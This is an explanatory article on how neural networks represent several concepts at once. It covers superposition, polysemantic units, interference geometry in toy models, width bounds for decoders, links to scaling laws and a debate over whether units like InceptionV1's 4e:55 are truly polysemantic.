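# How neural networks represent several concepts at once: superposition, interference and nonlinear combination

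## What it means to represent several concepts at once

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer is a row of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to it, and passes on one number, its activation. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights through many small corrections that reduce the network's errors. Engineers don't decide what each unit represents, so researchers have to find that out after training.

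Most inputs contain more than one concept. A photograph may show a dog and a car, and a sentence may be in French and about tax law. The network has to represent both concepts in the same layer at once, often with far fewer units than there are concepts an input might contain. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal computations, ask how networks do this and how much the representation of each concept changes when the other is present. Neuroscientists ask nearly the same question about brain cells that receive signals from two objects at once.

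### Units, features and directions

A layer's activation vector lists the activations of all its units in a fixed order. If the layer has two units, the vector is a point in a plane. The wide layers in the smallest GPT-2 language model have 3,072 units each, so their activation vectors are points in 3,072-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give "is written in French" and "contains a dog" as examples. The word is hard to define more precisely. Even *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, which set the terms for most later work, gives three working definitions without settling on one. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, starts instead from the concept, which it defines as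 a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts. By this definition, a network may well use concepts that people have no word for.

Sometimes a feature has a unit to itself. More generally it has a feature direction, a fixed pattern of activation across the layer that the network adds in when the feature is present, and adds in more strongly when the feature is stronger. If $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on some input and $w_i$ is its direction, the activation vector $h$ is

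$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d .$$

A familiar example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" leads to "queen", as if gender and royalty each had its own direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in this way. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation. Simple linear readouts and interventions along single directions work for a wide range of concepts, but researchers have also found features that no single direction captures.

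### Polysemanticity, superposition and the mixture response

Discussions of how networks handle several concepts tend to run three questions together, and the answers can come apart.

Polysemanticity describes how one unit responds across many inputs. A polysemantic unit responds to several apparently unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a case that Olah and colleagues described in 2017, a unit in a vision network that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Under the formal definition in Barez and colleagues, a unit is polysemantic if two distinct concepts each have an input that strongly activates it, and if tampering with its activation changes the network's behaviour with respect to both concepts. The definition doesn't require an input that contains both concepts, so a unit can qualify without being tested on one.

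Superposition means that a layer as a whole represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so with more than $m$ features, some feature directions must overlap, and a reading of one feature then picks up a little of the others. Prieto and colleagues split the definition into two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature, and a single decoder (a fixed procedure that computes feature strengths from the activation vector) must recover every feature to within a chosen error. Under the second condition, a two-unit layer with a thousand feature directions represents a thousand features only if the decoder can recover their strengths.

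The mixture response is the activation, in a single unit, along a feature direction or across a population of units, that results when one input contains two or more concepts. The purpose of measuring it is to compare it with the responses to each concept alone.

Superposition implies polysemantic units, at least in the loose sense. Each feature must change the activation of at least one unit, so if there are more features than units, at least one unit must respond to more than one feature. But polysemantic units do not imply superposition, as an example with two units can show.

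### A rotation that mixes the units and loses nothing

A layer with two units can represent two features, A ("contains a dog") and B ("contains a car"). In the simplest arrangement, unit 1 represents A and unit 2 represents B, so the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, A's becomes (0.71, 0.71) and B's (−0.71, 0.71). A feature's value can be read back by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction and adding the two products.

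| Present in the input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading of A | Reading of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

Both units now respond to dogs and to cars, so they are polysemantic. Yet the directions are still at right angles, the readings are exact in every row, and there are only as many features as dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same rotation to argue that polysemantic responses depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas rotating the axes doesn't change the overlap between directions. Studying mixtures one unit at a time can be misleading. In the bottom row, unit 1 is at zero when both concepts are present, as it would be for an empty picture, although the layer represents both perfectly.

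Whether a real network benefits from avoiding such a rotation depends on what happens to the activations next. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply a random invertible linear transformation to a set of word embeddings, apply its inverse to the weights that follow, and have an identical model with completely different coordinates, so the individual coordinates have no special meaning. A nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom and makes the unit axes a privileged basis. If a ReLU follows the rotated layer above, the negative activation for B alone becomes zero. The vector for A and B together is still (0, 1.41), but B alone at twice its usual strength now also gives (0, 1.41), and no decoder can tell the two cases apart. The unrotated arrangement avoids this problem, which creates an incentive for features to line up with units during training,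 but they often fail to do so even where this incentive exists.

### Other routes to polysemantic units

Scherlis and colleagues (2022) compare two causes of polysemanticity, rotation and a shortage of dimensions, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. In both cases, a unit receives some input when either feature is present, so the two causes look alike when measured at that unit. Several other causes produce the same effect.

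A unit can come to represent several features by chance. Before training, the weights are random, so some unit will correlate slightly better than the rest with any given feature, and training strengthens that lead. Lecomte and colleagues show in *Incidental polysemanticity* that, in a small model, a unit that starts out as the best match for both dogs and airplanes can end up representing both, even when plenty of other units are idle. With $n$ features and $m$ units, two given features share a best-matching unit with probability $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is $n(n-1)/(2m)$, or about five for a hundred features in a thousand units. In roughly half of the collisions, the two features push the unit in opposite directions, and those pairings survive training because a ReLU at the output separates positive from negative. Collisions become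 rare only when the number of units approaches the square of the number of features.

That model never trains on two features at once. If it did, their positive and negative contributions would cancel and both features would vanish. A reader of the post therefore predicted that the effect would shrink greatly, perhaps to nothing, once features appeared together often enough. The reply was that most unrelated features seldom appear together, which is plausible, though the model does not test it. The example also complicates the definitions. Opposite directions overlap as much as any two directions can, so such a pair meets both of Prieto and colleagues' conditions. But the layer has dimensions to spare, so it has no superposition if the term means a shortage of dimensions.

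Noise during training is another possible explanation, one of several competing hypotheses listed in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024). Dropout, for example, switches off units at random during training, so a feature that depends on one unit is lost whenever that unit is off. Spreading the feature over several units protects it, but each unit then carries parts of several features.

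A unit may also respond to two quantities because the network needs a combination of them. The product of $x$ and $y$ equals $\frac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$, so a network can multiply them using units that respond to their sum and difference. Each of these units responds to both $x$ and $y$, even though there are only two quantities to represent. A unit can also seem to respond to a jumble of concepts when it tracks a single concept that the researcher does not recognise.

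In language models, the common element among the inputs that activate a unit may be a word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared the activations for one word in two senses, such as a bank that lends money and the bank of a river, with the activations for two different words that share a sense. In all nine models they tested, activations overlapped more when the word was shared than when the meaning was. A unit that fires for both lenders and riversides may therefore be responding to the spelling of "bank". It is less clear how much polysemanticity this explains. When they corrected a standard polysemanticity score for this effect in GPT-2, between 6.5 and 10.4 per cent of the units flagged as polysemantic were no longer flagged, which they regard as a lower bound.

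A polysemantic unit is weak evidence for superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much basis rotation, training noise and a shortage of dimensions each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model. Researchers also disagree about whether polysemantic units encode unrelated things at all.

### What can happen when two concepts appear together

A unit, P, might have an activation of 1.0 when only concept A is present and 0.2 when only concept B is. These two values don't determine its activation when both are present, and several of the possible outcomes have names. A second unit, Q, with the opposite preference (0.2 for A and 1.0 for B), helps distinguish two of these outcomes.

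| Outcome | Rule for the response to A and B together | Unit P | Unit Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superadditivity | More than the sum | above 1.2, say 1.5 | above 1.2, say 1.5 |
| Addition | The sum | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Maximum | The larger of the two single responses | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Winner-take-all, A wins | The response to A alone | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Averaging | The mean of the two single responses | 0.6 | 0.6 |
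| Suppression | Less than the smaller single response | below 0.2, say 0.1 | below 0.2, say 0.1 |

Any response below 1.2 is sublinear, so the last four rows are all sublinear to different degrees. A maximum rule and a win for A give the same activation in P, but not the same pair of activations across the two units. Under the maximum rule, the pair is (1.0, 1.0), which reflects both concepts. Under winner-take-all, it is (1.0, 0.2), exactly what A produces alone, so B is not represented.

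Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, put averaging and winner-take-all on one scale. They recorded from face-selective cells in monkeys that were looking at a face and another object together, and described each cell's response as

$$R_{\text{pair}} = w R_{\text{face}} + (1-w) R_{\text{object}} .$$

A weight $w$ of 0.5 means averaging, and a weight of 1 means that the cell responds as if only the face were there. For unit P, with A in place of the face, the formula gives 0.6 and 1.0 at these weights. It reaches the additive value of 1.2 only at $w = 1.25$, but a share cannot exceed 1. The weight is therefore useful for distinguishing degrees of competition, but not for detecting addition. It can also vary within one cell. In one layout of the two objects, the weight rose from about 0 to about 1 as the face gained contrast, so "averaging"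 and "winner-take-all" can describe a condition as much as a cell.

The terms additive and superadditive come to this subject from research on neurons that combine sight, sound and touch. That research does not always compare the combined response with the sum of the single responses. *Measuring multisensory integration* describes the traditional test for enhancement, which requires the combined response to exceed the larger single response by a statistically significant margin. A response of 1.1 from unit P would count as enhancement by that test, although it is sublinear. The test for inhibition requires a response below the smaller single response, as in the last row of the table. Other writers use "suppression" whenever adding B lowers the response to A, a looser definition that also includes averaging.

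The choice of 1.0 and 0.2 also matters. If P responded equally to A and B, maximum, averaging and winner-take-all would all predict the same value. If P did not respond to B at all, addition and maximum would predict the same value. Bao and Tsao faced the first problem when they tested pairs of faces, so they used 1,000 different faces to ensure that each cell would respond more strongly to some than to others.

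Although the formula for $h$ is a sum, the activation vector for two concepts together need not be the sum of the vectors for each alone. Elhage and colleagues note that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from feature strengths to activations is linear. Suppose the dog feature has strength 1 when a dog is photographed alone and 0.5 when it is photographed beside a car, and the car feature changes in the same way. The activation vector for the pair is then the average of the two single vectors, even though every feature still lies along its own direction and the formula holds exactly. Departures from addition can therefore arise before the features reach the layer or in what the layer does to them.

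How a layer responds to a mixture of concepts also doesn't follow from whether it has polysemantic units or superposition. If the earlier two-unit layer, with one unit for dogs and one for cars, divides each activation by the layer's total, a dog alone gives (1, 0), a car alone gives (0, 1), and the two together give (0.5, 0.5). This layer averages the two responses, even though it has no polysemantic units and its directions don't overlap. The rotated layer has two polysemantic units, but before any ReLU, its response to both concepts together is exactly the sum of its responses to each alone.

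## How many features share few dimensions, and how they interfere

The two-unit layers above had as many dimensions as features, so each feature could be read exactly. With superposition, reading one feature also picks up others, and the angles between the feature directions determine the size and sign of this interference.

### Reading one feature out of a sum

Suppose that every feature direction has length 1. The simplest way to read feature $i$ from the activation vector $h = f_1 w_1 + \dots + f_d w_d$ is the multiply-and-add calculation from the two-unit example, called the dot product of $h$ and $w_i$. The result is

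$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j) .$$

The first term is the true strength of the feature, and the rest is interference. For directions of length 1, the dot product $w_i \cdot w_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call interference positive when another feature raises the reading and negative when it lowers it. Interference can distort the reading of an active feature or produce a reading for an absent one. Making the whole activation vector larger does not help, because the signal and the interference grow by the same factor (*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, 2026).

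A decoder can also read a feature along a direction other than the feature's own. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap in a plane. If the readout for "cat" is at right angles to the direction for "happy", happiness adds nothing to the reading. The same method works for "happy", so both readings can be exact. This is possible with two features in two dimensions, but when there are more features than dimensions, no set of readout directions can remove the interference from all of them at once.

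### Five features in a plane

Five directions can share a plane if they point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of cos 72°, or 0.31, and directions two steps apart have a dot product of cos 144°, or −0.81. The table gives the readings when each active feature has a strength of 1.

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
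|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Features 1 and 2 are neighbours, so each raises the other's reading to 1.31. Features 1 and 3 are two steps apart, and each nearly cancels the other's reading. In the bottom row, feature 2 has the highest reading even though it is absent. Its direction is halfway between the directions of features 1 and 3, so their sum points along it, with a length of 0.62. The activation vector is the same as if feature 2 alone were present at a strength of 0.62, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

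Interference can therefore raise or lower a feature's reading, or produce a reading for a feature that is absent. The effect differs between pairs, but an average can make it look uniformly sublinear. Across all ten pairs, five neighbouring and five two steps apart, the mean reading of an active feature is 0.75, although no single pair gives that value.

These readings are also strictly additive. The 0.19 for feature 1 in the bottom row is the sum of what features 1 and 3 produce separately along that direction, 1.00 and −0.81. Interference here distorts the reading of a feature's strength, but the readings still add. Additivity can fail for other reasons, such as a ReLU that sets the −0.81 to zero when feature 3 is active alone.

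### Why training settles on overlapping directions

Given errors like these, one might expect training to avoid superposition. Elhage and colleagues examined this with toy models, small networks whose features they chose themselves. The input is a list $f$ of $d$ feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$, whose columns are the feature directions, compresses the list into an activation vector $h = Wf$ with only $m$ entries. The network then has to rebuild the original list from $h$, using the same matrix in reverse, a bias $b$ for each feature and a ReLU:

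$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b) .$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat f$ and $f$, with more weight on features the researchers designated as important. For comparison, they also trained a linear model, identical except that it lacks the ReLU.

In one experiment, the networks had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear model represented the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen, whatever the sparsity. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. The overlap first involved the less important features and eventually the most important ones too.

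Representing an extra feature reduces the linear model's error, but once the dimensions are full, the added interference increases it by at least as much. A ReLU changes this by setting negative readings to zero, so negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active. In the pentagon, when only feature 1 is active, the only false readings left are 0.31 for each of its two neighbours.

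A negative bias can also remove the two remaining false readings. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading brings them to zero and leaves 0.69 for feature 1, which the network can restore to 1 by lengthening all its directions. This increases the error for weak features, so a feature with a strength of 0.5 now comes out at 0.28. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained pentagons had only a slight negative bias, with directions somewhat longer than 1 to compensate.

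Neither the bias nor the lengthening helps much when two features are active at once. With the values just described, when features 1 and 2 are active, each comes out at 1.45. When features 1 and 3 are active, both come out at zero, and only feature 2 appears in the output, at 0.45. Such failures have little effect on training because they are rare. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, a given pair is active together on only one input in ten thousand.

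### Two features in one dimension

How well a layer represents its features depends on the decoder as well as on the features' directions. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is present (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (0). A ReLU decoder takes the positive part of $h$ as the first feature and the negative part as the second. This recovers the features exactly unless both are present. They then cancel, and the decoder outputs 0 for both, as it does when neither is present.

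A common measure of recovery is $R^2$, the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for. For the ReLU decoder,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p} ,$$

which is 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01 and tends to 1 as the features become rarer. A linear decoder can only multiply $h$ by a constant and add another constant. Half of the variance in $h$ always comes from the other feature, so a linear decoder's $R^2$ cannot exceed 1/2, however sparse the features are. A researcher who tested this layer only with linear decoders might conclude that it represented neither feature well.

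Sharing the dimension also gives a lower expected squared error than devoting it to one feature, as long as $p$ is below 1/2. If the layer represents only one feature and the decoder always outputs 0 for the other, the error is $p$. With sharing and a ReLU, it is $2p^2$.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a less extreme example, with red, green and blue placed 120 degrees apart in a plane, so that every pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5. If red and green are both at full strength, the response along each one's direction drops from 1 to 0.5, which someone could easily mistake for averaging. Yet as long as no input contains more than two of the colours, each activation vector corresponds to exactly one combination of strengths, and a decoder that uses this limit can recover both strengths in full. If all three colours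 can be present, some combinations become indistinguishable. For example, a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) gives the same vector as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3).

### Which features get a direction, and where

A feature in a toy model can have a dimension to itself, share one or have no direction at all. To find out what determines this, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the sparsity of both features and made the second between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. The outcome changed abruptly, which they call a phase change. Calculating the loss, the error that training minimises, shows why. Each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement switches where two curves cross.

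Shi and colleagues describe a later, exact calculation in which Tom McGrath found another outcome for this two-feature case. When both features are important and often active, they can end up in nearly the same direction, and the layer then stores little more than their sum. Shi and colleagues also describe a result that Scherlis and colleagues derived for a toy model with a quadratic output, where sharing a dimension can be optimal only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values, and sparse features tend to have high kurtosis.

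With many features, the directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2} ,$$

where $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. For the pentagon, the denominator is $1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2 = 2.5$, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension, as one would expect with five features in two dimensions. The fractions in the trained networks clustered at a few values. Besides 2/5, there were clusters at 1/2 for pairs of opposite directions, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which are twisted cubes with eight corners in three dimensions. Opposite pairs were the usual arrangement over a wide range of sparsity.

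Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. In the toy models, the shapes occupy separate blocks of dimensions at right angles to each other, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its block. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this tidy geometry was at least partly peculiar to their model. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that when the features in a toy model use up all the available capacity, each feature must lie within a single block, and the directions in a block must form a tight frame, meaning that they cover all its dimensions evenly. This explains the shapes in toy models but doesn't show that language models contain them.

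Overlap may also be useful for more than saving space. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. Incidental interference occurs between features such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", which share dimensions because they seldom occur together. Structural interference occurs between features such as the days of the week, whose shared subspace may reflect their order. Removing structural interference would discard information about how the concepts relate.

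### Features that occur together and features that don't

Unlike the features in these experiments, the features of real inputs are not independent. A picture with fur probably also has ears and eyes. To imitate this, Elhage and colleagues made some groups of features active or inactive together. In the trained networks, features from the same group lay at right angles to one another if there was room, and otherwise side by side, so that the interference between them was positive. With still less room, two correlated features $a$ and $b$ collapsed into a single direction for $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and the difference between them was lost. Features that never occurred together tended to overlap, especially in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference.

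All three stages of this sequence for correlated features can matter in one network. When six sparse features formed three correlated pairs in a plane, their directions made a hexagon with the partners in each pair next to each other. As the features became more frequent, each pair gradually merged. In larger models, features within a correlated group were nearly at right angles, even though the layer as a whole was in superposition. If this holds in real networks, concepts that usually appear together may interfere much less than the average overlap suggests.

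Training tends to put the most damaging overlaps between features that rarely occur together. In a pentagon, features 1 and 3, for example, would probably represent concepts that almost never appear in the same input. A researcher who pastes two unrelated objects into one picture may activate such a pair and therefore measure more interference than the network produces on ordinary inputs.

Adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause errors, also exploit interference. In a layer with superposition, slight changes to many other features add up to a false reading of the targeted one. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to changes a tenth the size of an average input. The vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. However, the experiment does not rule out other explanations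 for adversarial examples in full-sized networks.

### How small the overlaps can be

Simple geometry sets a lower limit on overlap. If $d$ directions of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, with $d$ larger than $m$, then

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \ge \frac{d(d-m)}{m} .$$

Shi and colleagues derive this from the matrix of dot products, $W^\top W$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to $d$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which has a minimum of $d^2/m$, reached when the $m$ eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the diagonal entries' contribution, $d$, gives the bound, $d^2/m - d$. For five directions in a plane the bound is 7.5, and the pentagon achieves it.

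The Welch bound concerns the worst pair. At least one pair must overlap by

$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \ge \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}} .$$

For five directions in a plane, the bound is 0.61, and the pentagon's worst overlap is higher, at 0.81. When there are many more features than dimensions, the bound approaches $1/\sqrt{m}$. In a layer with 3,072 units, that is about 0.018, so two features in a wide layer can interfere with each other very little. If every overlap must stay below a fixed small value, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

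### How much width each decoder needs

Many small overlaps can still add up. Suppose that at most $k$ features are active at once, each with a strength no greater than 1. To keep the total interference on any reading below $\varepsilon$, even when all the contributions have the same sign, it is enough to keep every overlap below $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions overlap by roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the width must grow as the square of $k$. Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order $k^2 \log d$ suffices for a linear decoder, and that no cleverer choice of feature and readout directions can do much better. The minimum is of order

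$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{d}{k} .$$

A decoder that uses sparsity needs much less width. Basis pursuit, a method from compressed sensing, looks for the feature strengths with the smallest total magnitude that would produce exactly the observed $h$. With suitable feature directions, which can be chosen at random, it recovers every combination of $k$ active features from a width of order $k \log(d/k)$. Doubling the number of active features then roughly doubles the width this decoder needs, but roughly quadruples the width a linear decoder needs.

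The linear figure is probably more relevant inside a network, because a unit in the next layer computes only one weighted sum and cannot run a search. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an increasing function such as a ReLU does not substantially lower the width needed to detect which features are present, if the decoder has to work for every combination. This is consistent with the ReLU's success in the toy models, where training minimises the average error and the combinations that cause errors are rare.

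Ivanitskiy and colleagues quantify the difference between typical and worst cases. In their version of the toy model, features are either present or absent, and the decoder only has to identify which are present. For suitable directions, it can decode nearly all random combinations of up to about $m/\log d$ features. If it must decode every combination, the limit falls to about $\sqrt{m}$. The limit is lower because all the interference in the worst combination has the same sign, whereas interference from a random set of features is partly positive and partly negative, so most of it cancels.

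| Decoder | Guarantee | Width needed for $k$ active features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Strengths to within a small error, for every combination | About $k^2$, up to logarithms |
| Linear with bias and ReLU | Which features are present, for every combination | About $k^2$, up to logarithms |
| Linear with bias and ReLU | Which features are present, for nearly all random combinations | About $k \log d$ |
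| Sparse optimisation | Exact strengths, for every combination | About $k \log(d/k)$ |

In one example, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and every pair overlaps by exactly 1/7 in absolute value. A theorem guarantees that a ReLU decoder with the right bias can identify any three active features. No bias works for some combinations of four, although the combination of six used as an illustration decodes correctly.

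All these widths are for storing features and reading them back. Computing new features from overlapping ones can take considerably more.

### Interference and the size of language models

As language models grow, their loss falls along a fairly smooth curve known as a scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that interference accounts for part of this curve. They used a toy model like that of Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 features that occurred at different frequencies. They controlled the degree of superposition separately from the data by changing how strongly training pulled the lengths of the feature vectors towards zero or one.

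With weak superposition, the network represented only the most frequent features. Its loss came from the features it left out, so the benefit of extra width depended on how quickly frequency declined from common features to rare ones. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from overlap between them. When many directions are well spread in a space of $m$ dimensions, their average squared overlap is about $1/m$, and the loss fell at close to that rate as the width $m$ increased. The measured exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions, where 1 means that doubling the width halves the loss. The loss did not follow this pattern when a few features were far more common than the rest.

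Liu and colleagues also found that the loss was roughly proportional to the number of active features. A follow-up, *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), finds this relationship only in narrow networks. In an experiment with 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average, narrow networks still gave some features substantial directions and others almost none. Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width, while the interference from keeping it shrinks as the network widens. Above a critical width of order $E \log(d/E)$, where $E$ is the average number of active features, every feature gets a direction. The loss then falls as $1/m$ and grows roughly as $E^2$. Doubling the number of active features therefore increases the total error about fourfold, so each feature is read less accurately when more are active.

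Liu and colleagues tested the idea on four open families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature. Its direction was the corresponding row of the output matrix, which converts the model's final activation vector into a score for every next token. These models have more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, and every token's direction had substantial length, which is strong superposition by the toy model's standard. The mean squared overlap between directions fell roughly as one over the width, though the measurements were too noisy to fit a line. When the researchers fitted the models' loss on four collections of text, the part that depended on width had an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied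 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both exponents are near the predicted value of 1, but the evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$, so the overlap measurement shows mainly that the tokens are spread across the available dimensions. Wider models are usually also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss from processing in the intermediate layers would have to fall at a similar rate to produce the measured exponent. Shi and colleagues add that measurements of the output matrix do not show what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Only one token comes next, so the features in that matrix are also alternatives to one another, and their overlap is not direct evidence about interference between concepts present in the same text.

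## Whether single units encode unrelated concepts

Toy models show that unrelated features can share units when a network has too few dimensions, but not how often this happens in networks trained on photographs or text. For several years, much of the field believed that it was common. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had supplied the evidence for this belief argued that he and his colleagues had misinterpreted it.

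### The evidence for mixed units

A well-known polysemantic unit is 4e:55, unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. It responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, presented it as a clear case of one unit encoding unrelated concepts. The paper also described a circuit, a group of connected units, in which a car detector in one layer seemed to feed a set of dog units in the next. Olah and colleagues took this to mean that the network was storing information about the car across the dog units, in a combination from which later units could recover it.

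Units in language models looked even less coherent. In a one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A rater scored the interpretability of the model's units out of 14. The median score was 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about a unit with that score.

Sparse probing gave more mixed results. In this method, researchers train a linear classifier to detect a feature, such as whether a text is in French, from the activations of only a few units. If one unit is enough, it may be dedicated to that feature. If the classifier needs several units, and each also responds to other things, the feature is spread over polysemantic units, as expected under superposition. Researchers who applied the method to language models in 2023 found clear examples of both. However, a successful probe is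 limited evidence that a unit is dedicated to one feature, because the unit may also respond to something that the test texts don't contain.

In the same year, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI tried to explain all 307,200 units in the wide layers of GPT-2 XL automatically. A stronger language model, GPT-4, read passages marked with one unit's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the unit responded to. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the unit's activation on each token, and the project scored the explanation by comparing the predictions with the real activations. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, 5,203 units (1.7 per cent) had explanations that captured more than half of the variance in their activations.

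### The V shape, and the car among the dogs

The challenge came from Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He argues that networks seldom put unrelated concepts into one unit, so researchers can study most units directly. He had looked hundreds of times at the grid of images that activate unit 4e:55. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he describes spending a few seconds, for the first time, asking what one thing the images might have in common. Almost at once he saw a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle.

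This reading is better tested on images other than cats and cars, because Cammarata chose the description to fit those two. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the unit also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

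Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. So the unit may still be polysemantic by the formal definition of Barez and colleagues, which doesn't depend on what the concepts share. The V shape explains why the unit responds to both, which undermines the claim that the pairing is arbitrary. But when a photograph contains both a cat and a car, the activation of 4e:55 can't indicate which of them supplied the V, so other units have to.

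Cammarata also withdraws the example of a circuit that seemed to spread its representation of a car across dog units. He now finds that no later unit uses that combination to recover the car, so there is little reason to think the network stored it there. To his knowledge, nobody has published a different circuit that does show this kind of storage.

His most direct evidence against a shortage of units comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost no units in the last layer were easy to interpret. He added architectural improvements that later researchers had devised to help deep layers learn, without changing the size of the network or its training data. He now judges 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that units in the smallest versions cover coarser concepts, so that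 one unit responds to many kinds of car, while in larger versions separate units respond to specific kinds. If a shortage of units forced unrelated concepts together, the smallest versions should have the most mixed units, so this is the pattern we would least expect under that explanation. The result does depend on his own judgement of what is interpretable.

### How a unit can acquire several meanings

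Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a unit's response extends from one pattern to a neighbouring one, and then to the next. One language-model unit first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these patterns could reasonably call the unit polysemantic.

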